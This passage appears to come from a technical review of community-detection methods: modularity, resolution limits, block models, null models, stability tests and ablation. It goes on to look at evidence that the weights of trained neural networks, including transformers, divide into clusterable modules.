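A better search does not help if the score itself is highest for the wrong partition. Fortunato and Barthélemy demonstrate this with a ring of 30 cliques, which are groups in which every node is tied to every other. Each clique has five nodes and 10 internal edges, and one edge connects it to each neighbouring clique. The whole ring has 330 edges. The obvious communities are the 30 cliques, each with a total degree of 22:

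Q = 30 × [ 10/330 − (22/660)² ] ≈ 0.876

Merging neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 15 communities, each with 21 internal edges and a total degree of 44:

Q = 15 × [ 21/330 − (44/660)² ] ≈ 0.888

The pairs have the higher modularity, even though only one of 25 possible edges joins the two cliques in each pair. Under the null model, which places edges at random, the expected number of edges between two neighbouring cliques is 22 × 22 / 660, or about 0.73. The one real edge exceeds this, so merging the cliques raises the score. In a ring of 20 cliques, the expected number is 1.1, so the cliques stay separate. Adding ten cliques on the far side of the ring therefore changes whether merging two cliques raises modularity, even though their own edges stay the same.

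Fortunato and Barthélemy show that, in a graph with L edges, two connected modules can merge in this way if each has fewer than about √(L/2) internal edges, even if they are cliques joined by a single edge. In a graph with a million edges, this includes cliques of up to 38 nodes. Groups with more edges to the rest of the graph can merge at much larger sizes. A mechanism as small as the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an" could easily merge into a larger community.

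The problem also appears in real networks. Fortunato and Barthélemy maximized modularity in five of them, then again inside each community. In a yeast gene network, 9 communities became 57, and in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, 4 became 15. The finer partitions had lower modularity, but each smaller group still had more internal edges than expected by chance, so the original communities clearly contained further structure. Fortunato and Barthélemy do not claim that the smaller groups are the correct ones, because the procedure ignores edges between the original communities while splitting them.

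Modularity's resolution limit depends on how edge weights are distributed. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009) describes a weighted network of cliques in which merging two cliques never raises modularity, even though each clique has the same internal and external weight as in a ring of cliques where merging does raise it. Since most graphs of neural networks are weighted, the formula based on edge counts is only a rough guide to which groups modularity maximization could miss.

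### Changing the resolution

One response is to keep Louvain's intermediate results. Blondel and colleagues ran Louvain on the ring of 30 cliques and found that the first pass returned the individual cliques, while the second merged them in pairs. They suggest that users can examine the communities at each level. This preserves the small groups, but users still have to decide which level to use, and choosing the one with the higher modularity would give them the pairs.

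Another reply is to multiply the expected share of edges by a resolution parameter γ:

Q_γ = Σ_s [ l_s / L − γ ( d_s / 2L )² ]

Ordinary modularity has γ = 1, and higher values lead to more communities. In the ring, the expected number of edges between neighbouring cliques becomes 0.73γ, which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 1.36. Keeping the cliques separate then scores higher than merging them into pairs. A researcher who uses several values of γ gets several partitions. Shai, Stanley and colleagues (2017) caution in *Case studies in network community detection* that it is unclear how best to interpret the different numbers of communities.

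The Constant Potts Model (CPM), which takes its name from a physical model of interacting spins, removes the dependence on the size of the graph. Traag and colleagues write it as

H = Σ_c [ e_c − γ n_c (n_c − 1) / 2 ]

where e_c is the number of edges inside community c and n_c is its number of nodes. The term n_c (n_c − 1) / 2 is the number of pairs in the community, so γ acts as a threshold for density. Communities should have at least a fraction γ of their possible edges, and fewer than that should run between communities. Merging two neighbouring cliques in the ring adds one edge and 25 pairs, which raises the score only if γ is below 1/25, or 0.04. That threshold is the same for 30 cliques or 30 million. With γ = 0.5, the separate cliques score 150 and the pairs score −22.5. Louvain and Leiden can both search for partitions with a high CPM score.

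Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov proposed a formal test in 2011 for whether a method has a resolution limit. A method passes if any set of communities taken from an optimal partition is still an optimal partition of the part of the graph it covers. CPM passes this test, but modularity does not. However, *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) points out that a method can pass and still miss obvious communities. For example, a method that returns every connected piece of a graph as one community passes, but it would return the whole ring of cliques as a single community.

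A single value of γ also cannot suit every mixture of communities. Suppose the graph with the cliques also contains a looser community of 200 nodes and 500 edges, with 250 of these edges between its two halves. Modularity separates the cliques only if γ is high enough to make the expected number of edges between two of them exceed 1. At that value, the expected number between the halves of the looser community is over 500, more than the actual 250, so modularity splits that community. CPM has the same problem, because only 2.5% of the pairs in the looser community have an edge, which is below the 4% threshold needed to separate the cliques. A neural network could well contain both small, tight mechanisms and large, loose ones, and a single setting would then either merge some of the small ones or split some of the large ones.

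CPM also doesn't adjust for node degree. It applies the same threshold to every pair of nodes, whereas modularity compares each pair with an expected edge weight that rises with the nodes' degrees. If some neurons appear for almost every prompt, the edge weights therefore need correcting before CPM can give useful groups.

### Similar ties, flow and overlap

Some functional groups may have few ties among their own members. For example, if each writer in the earlier team of one planner, three writers and one reviewer exchanges messages only with the planner and the reviewer, the writers have the same role but no edges between them. Putting the writers in one group and the planner and reviewer in another gives a modularity of −0.5, lower than the 0 for leaving the team undivided.

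A stochastic block model can find the writers. It assumes that each node belongs to a group and that the probability of an edge depends only on the two nodes' groups:

P(edge between i and j) = p_g(i)g(j)

The algorithm searches for the groups and probabilities that best explain the observed graph. Dividing the team by role gives edge probabilities of 0 within groups and 1 between them, so the likelihood of the observed graph is 1. With all five agents in one group, the best single probability is 0.6, because 6 of the 10 possible edges exist, and the likelihood is only about 0.001. Giving every node its own group also produces a likelihood of 1 for any graph, because every pair then has its own probability. The user must therefore fix the number of groups or choose a method that penalizes unnecessary ones. Betzel notes that block models can also find a core with a periphery around it.

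Block models are an attractive choice for weight graphs, where neurons in the same layer usually have no edges between them but may send their outputs to the same neurons in the next layer.

Infomap looks for groups in which a random walker stays for a long time. It does this by searching for the partition that allows the shortest record of the walker's path. The record can reuse the same short codewords in different groups, just as two towns can both have a High Street, but it needs extra codewords whenever the walker moves between groups. A good partition therefore makes these moves rare. For the two triangles, a single code for all the nodes takes about 2.56 bits per step, and a code with two communities takes about 2.32. Because a walker can follow one-way edges, Infomap can use the direction of messages or of influence between neurons. It cannot use negative weights, because the probability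 of a step cannot be negative.

All the methods so far put each node in exactly one group, but a neuron may take part in several mechanisms and an agent may work on several projects. Some methods that allow overlapping groups sort the edges instead of the nodes, so a node belongs to every group that contains one of its edges. Clique percolation instead forms communities by joining small cliques that share almost all of their nodes.

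Speaker-listener label propagation gives each node a list of labels that starts with only the node's own name. The algorithm takes each node in turn as the listener. It draws one label at random from each neighbour's list, with common labels more likely to be drawn. It then adds the most frequently drawn label to the listener's list. After many rounds, it removes labels that make up less than a chosen share of a node's list. If a neuron's list is 70% label X, 25% label Y and 5% label Z, a 10% threshold puts the neuron in communities X and Y, while a 30% threshold leaves it only in X. The amount of overlap therefore depends partly on the user's choice of threshold. Because the draws are random, different runs can also give different communities. Traag and colleagues note that earlier researchers had found disconnected communities in ordinary label propagation, the simpler method this one extends.

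The following table describes the basic form of each method. Researchers have extended several of them to handle directed edges or overlapping groups.

| Method | What it optimizes | What the user sets | Directed edges | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain | Modularity or CPM | γ | No | No |
| Leiden | Modularity or CPM | γ, number of runs | No | No |
| Spectral clustering | Approximate n-cut | Number of groups | No | No |
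| Stochastic block model | Likelihood of the graph | Number of groups, or a penalty for extra ones | Yes | No |
| Infomap | Length of the record of a random walk | Usually nothing | Yes | No |
| Speaker-listener label propagation | No overall score | Number of rounds, label threshold | Yes | Yes |

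## How can a real module be told from an artefact?

A set of communities may be no better than what a random graph would give, or may change when the algorithm runs again. Communities that pass both checks may still not match what researchers know about the nodes, or may match it but have no distinct function. These four problems are listed roughly in order of how much work it takes to test for them, from least to most.

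### Chance

Random graphs can have high modularity. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) gives the example of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge. This produces about 400 edges and no groups except by accident. Such a graph typically has a partition into seven modules with about 36 edges inside each, while a random division into seven would have about 8. The resulting modularity is about 0.49, higher than the 0.36 of the two triangles of colleagues. There are so many possible partitions that at least one nearly always has a large share of the edges inside its modules, and the algorithm searches for such a partition.

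A regular graph can score even higher. A ring of 10,000 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, has a modularity of 0.98 when cut into 100 arcs of 100 nodes. Moving every cut one node along gives different groups with the same score.

Layered networks have some of this structure by construction. Suppose a network has eight equally wide layers and every neuron connects with weight 1 to every neuron in the next layer, so the network has no groups apart from its layers. Putting the first four layers in one group and the last four in another still gives a modularity of 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36, because only one of the seven sets of connections crosses the boundary.

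Guimerà and colleagues conclude that researchers must always compare modularity with a null model. The comparison depends on which properties of the network the null model keeps. Degree-preserving rewiring takes two edges, a–b and c–d, replaces them with a–d and c–b, and repeats this many times. Every node keeps its degree, which is its number of edges, although its total weight can change if the edges have different weights. Keeping the degrees matters because, according to *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution*, the modularity of random graphs scales with the average of √k divided by the average of k, where k is the degree. This ratio is 0.25 if every node has 16 edges, but 0.21 if half the nodes have 1 edge and half have 31, even though the average degree is still 16.

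Unrestricted rewiring also destroys the layers, so the eight-layer network would score far above its rewired versions. Swapping edges only between the same two layers avoids this. But in a fully connected network, all the edges already exist, so the researcher can only shuffle their weights.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it randomizes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire edges anywhere | Each node's number of edges | Layers, and which nodes have edges between them |
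| Rewire edges between the same two layers | Layers, and each neuron's number of edges to each adjacent layer | Which neurons in adjacent layers have edges between them |
| Shuffle weights between the same two layers, leaving zeros in place | Layers, the position of every edge, and the set of weights | Which edge has which weight, and so each neuron's total weight |
| Shuffle weights and zeros together | Layers, the number of edges, and the set of weights | The position and weight of every edge |

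Shuffling the weights evens out the neurons' total weights, so a network can differ from its shuffled versions simply because training gave a few neurons large weights and left many others with weights close to zero. The shuffle also leaves zero weights in place, which preserves any groups that pruning created. A pruned network could therefore have real groups and still score no higher than its shuffled versions.

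Suppose a trained network has a modularity of 0.42, and 100 shuffled versions have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The z-score is

z = (0.42 − 0.35) / 0.02 = 3.5

If the shuffled scores follow a normal distribution, a score this high would occur about once in 4,300 shuffles. Without that assumption, the researcher can only claim a probability of about 1 in 100 or less, provided none of the 100 shuffled networks reached 0.42. The trained network very probably has some structure that shuffling removes, but the shuffled networks reach most of its score without that structure. The researcher also has to search the shuffled networks for modules as thoroughly as the real one, because a less thorough search would lower their scores and exaggerate the difference.

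Peixoto (2021), in *Significant community structure via statistical tests?*, criticizes researchers who use this comparison to justify communities found by methods that ignore statistical evidence. The z-score applies to the whole graph, not to any particular group. For example, if 40 nodes in a random graph of 1,000 were densely connected to one another, the graph's modularity could be well above the null mean, but the algorithm would also divide the other 960 nodes into meaningless communities.

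### Stability

Even in a graph with clear groups, many partitions can have almost the same modularity. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset trace this to the small penalty for merging groups. If a graph has k equal groups, merging two of them lowers modularity by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. Suppose the 20 groups form a line, with a few edges between neighbours. There are 10,945 ways to merge some or all of them into pairs of neighbours, and even merging all 20 lowers modularity by at most 0.05. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the number of groups, so the best partition is hardest to find in the most modular graphs. Heuristic algorithms seldom return the best partition or even one that resembles it, according to *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return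 an Optimal Partition* (2023).

High-scoring partitions of the same network can differ even in their largest modules. Good and colleagues collected such partitions of the 482-node metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. Almost half of the disagreement between the partitions concerned the two largest modules, so a researcher could not trust even the broad outline of any one of them.

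The usual response is to run the algorithm many times and record D_ij, the fraction of runs that put nodes i and j in the same community. Betzel describes how researchers turn these fractions into a consensus partition. They treat D as a new graph and look for the partition that maximizes

Q_consensus = Σ ( D_ij − average of D ), summed over pairs in the same community

Since this graph has clearer groups than the original, the runs agree more closely. The researchers recompute D from the new partitions and repeat the procedure until every run gives the same result.

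This assumes that a single best partition exists and that every node belongs somewhere in it. If a neuron joins one group in 52 runs out of 100 and another group in 48, the consensus partition assigns it to one of them and hides the near tie. Publishing D with the consensus partition would show the near tie, which matters if the neuron takes part in both mechanisms.

To measure how far two partitions agree, researchers often use adjusted mutual information, or AMI. Mutual information, I, is the amount that a node's group in one partition reveals about its group in the other. AMI subtracts the amount expected by chance:

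AMI = ( I − E ) / ( H − E )

Here E is the average mutual information after randomly reassigning the nodes while keeping the group sizes, and H is the average entropy of the two partitions. A partition's entropy measures how uncertain a node's group is without any other information. (Some versions use the larger of the two entropies instead of the average.) For example, moving Cleo to Dev's group changes the six colleagues' two trios into a group of two and a group of four. Comparing the divisions before and after the move gives an I of 0.46 bits, an E of 0.18 and an H of 0.96, so the AMI is 0.28 / 0.78, or about 0.36. Moving one person out of six lowers the score this much because random divisions with the same group sizes already agree fairly often. Without the correction, partitions into many small groups would seem to agree even if they were unrelated.

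High agreement between runs can be misleading if all the runs use the same algorithm. Good and colleagues compared Louvain with simulated annealing, a slower search that sometimes accepts changes that lower the score. Simulated annealing found a wider range of good partitions of the *Treponema* network, and the average density of their modules varied more than twice as much. Louvain's runs therefore agreed partly because they explored a narrow range of partitions. Betzel recommends testing several methods and looking for groups they have in common.

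The resolution limit is one reason to repeat the analysis with different values of the resolution parameter γ. Betzel notes that the default value of 1 has no special status, and that researchers can choose the value at which repeated runs agree best. Agreement alone is not enough, because runs also agree perfectly when γ is so low that all the nodes form one group, or so high that each node forms its own. A partition that persists over a range of intermediate values is more convincing.

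A stable partition can still be due to chance. In Peixoto's network of 13 hubs with randomly joined edges, most runs would find the same 13 communities, because the edges are the same in every run. Repeating the analysis on new data is a stronger test. For a graph made from activations, a researcher could split the texts in half, build a graph from each half and calculate the AMI between the two partitions. Groups that arose by chance from the choice of texts should mostly differ between the halves. But if all the texts come from the same collection, groups that only reflect its mixture of subjects would appear in both.

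### Known labels

Researchers often check communities against known labels of the nodes, such as the departments of employees or the classes experts assign to neurons. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Structural communities versus ground truth*, compared communities with such labels in a collection of networks and found a poor match for every method they tried.

A mismatch between detected communities and known labels may mean that the method failed, but Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) give at least three other possible causes in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*. The labels may be unrelated to the ties, the labels and communities may reflect different aspects of the graph, or the graph may have no detectable communities.

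One example is a karate club with 34 members, which split into two factions while the anthropologist Wayne Zachary was studying it. Researchers commonly treat the factions as the correct communities. But under the ordinary stochastic block model, a division into leaders and followers fits the friendships better than the factions do. Under a version that allows for differences in how many friends members have, the best-fitting division is close to the factions, so this version appears to be the better method. If Zachary had recorded only who the club's officers were, the ordinary version might have appeared better, even though the friendships would have been the same.

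Peel and colleagues also prove two general results. First, a graph alone cannot determine its true communities, because different processes with different groups can produce the same graph. Second, a "no free lunch" theorem shows that every method has the same average accuracy, measured by AMI, over all possible community detection problems. This average counts every problem equally, including those nobody would meet in practice. One method may therefore still be best for a particular kind of graph, such as the weights of image networks, but its success on friendship networks is weak evidence of that.

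Labels remain useful as evidence. Peel and colleagues test whether a set of labels is related to a graph by fitting a block model with the labels as groups, then refitting it with the labels shuffled among the nodes. If the real labels fit the graph better than almost all the shuffled ones, they are probably related to its ties. Several attributes of the lawyers in a law firm passed this test on networks of friendship, shared work and advice, so no single attribute can be treated as the one correct grouping. The test also detects weak relations, so a low p-value does not mean that the labels and communities match closely.

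For language models, the labels are often less reliable than in these examples. If another language model wrote the feature descriptions, a mismatch could come from errors in them, and a match could arise because the descriptions and the graph depend on the same texts.

### Inferential and descriptive methods

Modularity maximization is a descriptive method because it looks for groups that fit a chosen definition, regardless of what produced the graph. Inferential methods, such as stochastic block models with a penalty for extra groups, look for a process that could have produced the graph. A model that includes the nodes' degrees can explain the network of 13 hubs without any groups. Peixoto (2021) argues that inferential methods separate structure from randomness, give more robust results, and should generally replace descriptive ones. Under some conditions, maximizing modularity is equivalent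 to fitting a simple block model, but *Statistical inference of assortative community structures* (2020) disputes that the two are interchangeable in practice. The equivalence generally conflicts with finding the most likely model, and even where it holds, it does not prevent overfitting.

Some researchers defend descriptive methods. Shai and colleagues treat communities as a first step that gives researchers ideas to investigate, and argue that the application should determine the method. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) says that the resolution limit and the many near-equal partitions call for cautious interpretation but do not invalidate modularity. Good and colleagues warn that the likelihoods used in inference can also have many near-equal solutions.

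Basic block models assume that each edge arises independently once the groups are known, which is a problem for graphs that link parts that appear together. In Shilov and colleagues' graph, every prompt adds thousands of pairs at once, so the edges are far from independent. Under a block model, the traces of individual prompts could look like strong evidence of groups.

Peixoto's argument is strongest when the communities are the finding, for example when a paper claims that training makes networks modular. If the communities are only used to pick candidates for ablation, a false one wastes an experiment but does little other harm, so a fast descriptive method may be good enough.

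### Function

The worm *C. elegans* is a good test of whether communities match functions, because biologists have mapped the wiring of its 302 neurons and know what many of them do. *Symmetry group factorization reveals the structure-function relation in the neural connectome* (Morone and Makse, 2019) ran Louvain on the circuits for moving forward and backward. These circuits contain command interneurons, which drive the movement, and motor neurons, which act on the muscles. Louvain's communities generally did not match these classes. For example, Louvain grouped AVBR, an interneuron with many connections, with the motor neurons it connects to.

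Morone and Makse instead looked for neurons that could be swapped with little change to the wiring. They allowed up to 25% of the connections to differ, because wiring varies by about that much between worms. The groups matched the known classes, even where neurons with the same role had few connections to each other. The comparison was not entirely independent of the labels, because Morone and Makse cited the worm atlas, as well as a difference in connection strength, when they separated two interneurons from two motor neurons with otherwise identical connections. Peel's warning also applies here, since an interneuron and the motor neurons it drives could be a working unit for forward movement despite belonging to different classes.

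Shai and colleagues describe another study of the worm, in which Granell, Gómez and Arenas had more success using modularity to analyse the whole nervous system. At the default resolution they found five communities, which mainly reflected where neurons lie in the body. They then looked for neurons that stayed together in at least 60% of 1,000 resolution settings, and found nine groups, each with fewer than ten neurons. They tentatively matched eight of these groups to functions such as withdrawing the head or responding to touch. They assigned these functions after seeing the groups, and many of the worm's neurons have several functions, which makes a plausible match easier to find.

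Ablation provides more direct evidence. A module is necessary for a task if the network fails at the task without it. Suppose a model answers 90% of additions and 95% of grammar questions correctly. Removing a community of 500 neurons lowers these scores to 20% and 93%. Removing random groups of 500 neurons whose activity is similar to the community's lowers them only to 88% and 94%, so the loss of 500 neurons does not by itself explain the damage to addition. If removing a second community harms grammar and spares addition, then addition is not simply the more fragile task.

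A community can be necessary for a task without performing it. For example, it might only pass the digits to the neurons that add them. Setting activations to zero can also put later layers into states that never occur in normal use, and this may be what causes the failure. Replacing each activation with its average over many texts reduces this risk.

A module is sufficient for a task, such as addition, if it can perform the task without the other modules. To test this, the researcher keeps the module, replaces the activity of all the other candidate modules with averages, and checks whether the model can still add. Some shared components usually have to stay, because the module needs its inputs and a route to the output, so the test can only show that the module is sufficient given the parts that were kept. A weaker test is to activate the module on a text where it is normally inactive and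 see whether the expected behaviour appears.

Ablating one module at a time can miss redundant modules. If two modules can each do addition, removing either one changes nothing, and a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Removing both reveals their role. If two modules instead each do half of a calculation, removing either one causes failure, so each is necessary but not sufficient.

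Testing combinations of modules quickly becomes impractical, since 300 modules form about 4.5 million triples. Sufficiency tests help, because either of two redundant modules can do the task without the other. More sensitive measurements also help. If two modules each add 4 points to the score of the right answer, and that answer needs 3 points to win, removing one module lowers the score by 4 but leaves the answer unchanged. Measuring the score fails if the second module is a backup that becomes active only when the first is missing, because the score may then hardly change until both are removed.

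## Do the weights of trained networks fall into communities?

### Grouping neurons by their connections

Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017), in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, were among the first to apply community detection to trained neural networks. They trained small networks with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and counted two neurons as connected if the absolute value of the weight between them exceeded a threshold. Within each layer, they grouped neurons that had similar connections to the layers before and after, using a probabilistic model much like a stochastic block model. They did not look for densely connected groups because neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other.

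To test their method against a known answer, they generated data from three small, independent random networks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs. They merged the data and trained a single network with 45 inputs and 45 outputs on it. Their method divided the trained network into three parts, one for each source. The division stayed mostly correct when they linked the three sources with up to seven extra bundles of connections, but not with eight or more.

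To test whether networks with clearer communities make better predictions, they also trained 300 networks at each of several settings on the synthetic data and compared each network's modularity with its error on new data. The correlation was −0.61 at one setting but 0.04 at another. A negative correlation is unsurprising on the synthetic data, because connections between unrelated sources can only add error. In networks trained on real statistics from 1,905 Japanese municipalities, modularity and error were almost uncorrelated (−0.028).

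In *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018) tried to measure what each community does. They replaced one input at a time with its average and recorded how much each community's activations changed. They then replaced a community's activations with their averages and recorded how much each output changed. In a network that recognizes ten kinds of simple drawing, one community depended on the area around the top of the heart shape and helped recognize hearts and diamonds. But several communities in the same layer used similar parts of the image or affected similar outputs, which made it hard to give each one a role.

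The 2017 paper states that the field had no statistical test for such structures. The method would also have found communities in a network with random weights, so the results on real data don't show that training produced the communities.

### Absolute and relative clusterability

Filan and colleagues compared trained networks with networks whose weights were randomized. They built a graph from the absolute values of a network's weights, divided it into 12 groups by spectral clustering and calculated the normalized cut (n-cut). The lower the n-cut, the more clusterable the network is in absolute terms. To measure relative clusterability, they shuffled the weights within each layer, zeros included, and clustered 50 shuffled copies in the same way. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies, the p-value is just under 0.02.

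The n-cut divided by 12 is the average share of a group's edge weight that leaves the group. If edge weight were distributed without regard to group across 12 equal groups, eleven-twelfths of each group's weight would leave it and the n-cut would be 11. The main experiments used multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Before training, their n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4.

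The following table gives average results for MLPs trained on handwritten digits. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, and L1 and L2 are penalties on the absolute and squared values of the weights. Pruning removed 90% of the weights.

| Training | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.024 | 10.165 | 5 of 5 |
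| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.880 | 9.183 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 8.350 | 9.247 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 and pruning | 10.063 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 and pruning | 8.335 | 8.599 | 3 of 5 |

Plain and dropout-trained networks were reliably more clusterable than their shuffled copies, and results for small pictures of clothing were similar. But the clustering was weak in absolute terms. Even with dropout and pruning, about 70% of a group's edge weight left the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies.

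An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used 4 groups and 320 shuffled copies. It describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Its results for MLPs trained on CIFAR-10 photographs were less favourable. Without dropout, only one of ten pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, and five had a higher n-cut than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten had a lower n-cut than all their copies. These networks classified only about 42% of new photographs correctly, so the results may be weak evidence about networks that perform well.

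The L1 results show that an absolute n-cut can be misleading. The shuffled copies have by far the lowest n-cut in the table, although they have learned nothing. This may be because L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling scatters the large weights, so many of them join two neurons that are only weakly connected to any others, and each such pair forms an almost isolated group. Some L2 networks had n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues considered these scores unrepresentative and retrained the networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero.

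### Pruning, dropout and learning

Filan and colleagues chose pruning because pressure to use fewer connections may have produced modularity in living things. But pruning also lowers the n-cut by making the graph sparse, since chance leaves larger gaps between groups when there are fewer edges. In plain networks, pruning lowered the n-cut by about 1.1, and the n-cut of the shuffled copies fell by about 1.0. Most of the improvement therefore came from sparsity. The rest came from a wider gap between trained and shuffled networks, which grew from about 0.14 to 0.30.

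To see whether the positions of the remaining weights explained this gap, they also shuffled only the non-zero weights, leaving the zeros in place. These copies had lower n-cuts than fully shuffled ones, so pruning had removed weights in a pattern that made the network easier to divide. The trained networks had even lower n-cuts, so the sizes of the surviving weights mattered too.

Dropout tripled the gap between pruned networks and their shuffled copies, from 0.30 to 0.90. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* notes that one might instead expect dropout to make networks harder to divide, because a neuron that may lose any of its inputs should spread its weight over many of them. The paper leaves open why dropout has this effect and, more broadly, why trained networks are so clusterable.

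In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks trained on a task with separate parts formed four clear groups of connections when a parameter α was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0. Dropout is also a form of noise, so it could act through a similar mechanism, but this is speculation until someone tests it with dropout.

Clusterability accompanies learning rather than training alone, even when networks only memorize random labels. Filan and colleagues trained MLPs on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks failed to learn. The networks' n-cuts stayed in the range of untrained networks, and after pruning they were no lower than those of shuffled copies. With only 3,000 noise images and more training, networks without dropout memorized every label. All ten of these networks had lower n-cuts than all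 their shuffled copies, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15. This gap was at least as large as for networks trained on real digits.

This result fits poorly with the idea that groups form because a task has separate parts. Filan and colleagues tested that idea more directly with images that contained two digits side by side. In one version, both digits were the same and the network had to name the digit. In the other, the digits were unrelated and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could usefully process each half separately before adding. After pruning, the n-cut of networks trained on sums was 0.72 below the shuffled average, compared with 0.11 below for networks trained on matching digits. When images of clothing replaced the digits, the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35, and the n-cut itself was slightly higher for sums.

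Results from networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines were also evidence against the idea. If different neurons had specialized in each kind of image, the n-cut should have been lower than for either kind alone. Without dropout, it was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks gave much less consistent results. The last three networks in this table are large models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG, ResNet and Inception are families of image networks.

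| Network | N-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits, pruned | 10.462 | 10.034 | 0 of 5 below all copies |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.133 | 3.603 | 0 of 5 below all copies |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, dropout and pruned | 6.341 | 7.977 | 5 of 5 below all copies |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.800 | 8.213 | Below at least 99 of 100 copies |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.125 | 4.185 | Below at least 99 of 100 copies |
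| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.906 | 2.938 | Below at least 99 of 100 copies |

Pruning made the small networks harder to divide than their shuffled copies. L2 regularization had the opposite effect before pruning, with an n-cut of 8.05 against 10.25 on digits, but this advantage disappeared after pruning. Of 25 VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 without pruning, only one had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. Such networks are not usually pruned, so the good result for pruned VGGs with dropout may not apply to the ones people normally use.

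All six ImageNet models that Filan and colleagues tested were relatively clusterable, but some differed very little from their shuffled copies. ResNet-50's n-cut is about 60 standard deviations below the average for its shuffled copies, but only 1.4% lower. Inception-V3 has a low n-cut because its designers built it with parallel branches. Its shuffled copies keep those branches and have n-cuts almost as low, so training contributed very little to the division.

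### Activation functions

Aswani and Sethi (2020), in *Activation Functions*, tested whether the activation function affects clusterability by comparing the ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve with values between 0 and 1, in MLPs with the same four hidden layers of 256 neurons. When they divided the networks into four groups, the n-cut was lower with the sigmoid in every comparison. On digits without dropout, for example, the sigmoid network had an n-cut of 2.10 and 97% accuracy, compared with 2.37 and 98% for the ReLU network. The sigmoid also had the lower n-cut when they replaced the weights with correlations between connected neurons. They suggest that weights change more gradually during training with the sigmoid because its slope varies smoothly, while the ReLU's is always 0 or 1, but they did not test this explanation.

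The evidence is weak because Aswani and Sethi trained only one network for each combination and made no shuffled copies. The sigmoid might just produce a different spread of weights, which a comparison with shuffled copies would reveal. Weight graphs are also hard to compare across activation functions, since a ReLU network's weights can be rescaled without changing its output and a sigmoid network's generally cannot. Aswani and Sethi conclude that dropout lowers the n-cut too, but each of their two sets of results has an exception. In one, dropout raised the n-cut of the sigmoid network trained on digits from 2.10 to 2.13.

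### Transformers

Language models are transformers, which alternate attention components with blocks of ordinary neurons. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) repeated the test on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. Zhang turned each of its 12 blocks of neurons into a separate graph with 768 inputs, 3,072 hidden neurons and 768 outputs, then divided each graph into 12 groups and compared its n-cut with those of 20 shuffled copies.

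Without pruning, the n-cut was on average 0.27 lower than in the shuffled copies. The gap was 0.45 in each of the first three blocks but only 0.12 in the last. The gap is certainly not due to chance, since the scores of shuffled copies vary by only about 0.002. But it is small: the average group keeps only about two percentage points more of its edge weight within the group than in a shuffled network. Pruning 70% of the weights widened the gap to 0.54. Pruning 90% widened it to 1.03 but lowered accuracy from 84% to 62%.

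Most of the increase at 70% was due to which weights pruning removed. The gap was 0.33 when the comparison was with shuffled copies that kept the zeros in place. This agrees with the results for MLPs, which were also more clusterable than their shuffled copies, with and without pruning.

Zhang left out attention, and each group had to stay within one block, so the test doesn't show whether the whole transformer divides into communities. No comparable test on the weights of a language model seems to have been published, though one could easily have been missed.

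### What follows from a low normalized cut

A low absolute n-cut is weak evidence of anything learned, because sparse weights, a few very large weights or a branched architecture can all produce one. A low relative n-cut is better evidence because it shows that the network is easier to divide than it would be if the same weights were arranged at random within each layer.

Even so, part of the difference may arise because some neurons have more total weight than others, which shuffling evens out. For example, pixels at the edge of a digit image are almost always black, so training barely changes their weights, and pruning may remove most of those weights. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the networks that memorized noise had no such pixels and were still relatively clusterable.

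The n-cut also counts every group equally, however small. In a division into 12 groups, one nearly isolated group of a few neurons can lower the score by almost 1, as much as a substantial improvement in all the other groups would. In a typical block of Zhang's transformer, about two of the 12 groups contained less than 1% of the block's nodes before pruning, and about five did afterward. Some of the gap of 1.03 could therefore come from a few nearly isolated neurons, while the other groups, which contain nearly all the nodes, may be little better separated than before.

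A low n-cut does not mean that the network's computations are separate or simple. Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the transformer's decisions about one class, such as alligators, when all other activations were replaced by averages. This set contained 15.0% of the nodes in the unpruned model and 15.8% after pruning either 70% or 90% of the weights. After pruning, the sets for different classes also overlapped at least as much as before. These sets are not the groups found by clustering, so the comparison does not show whether any particular group has a function. Testing that requires ablation.

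A network with a high n-cut may still have functional modules, because the modules may be directions in the activations rather than groups of neurons, as they are in Saha and colleagues' recurrent networks.

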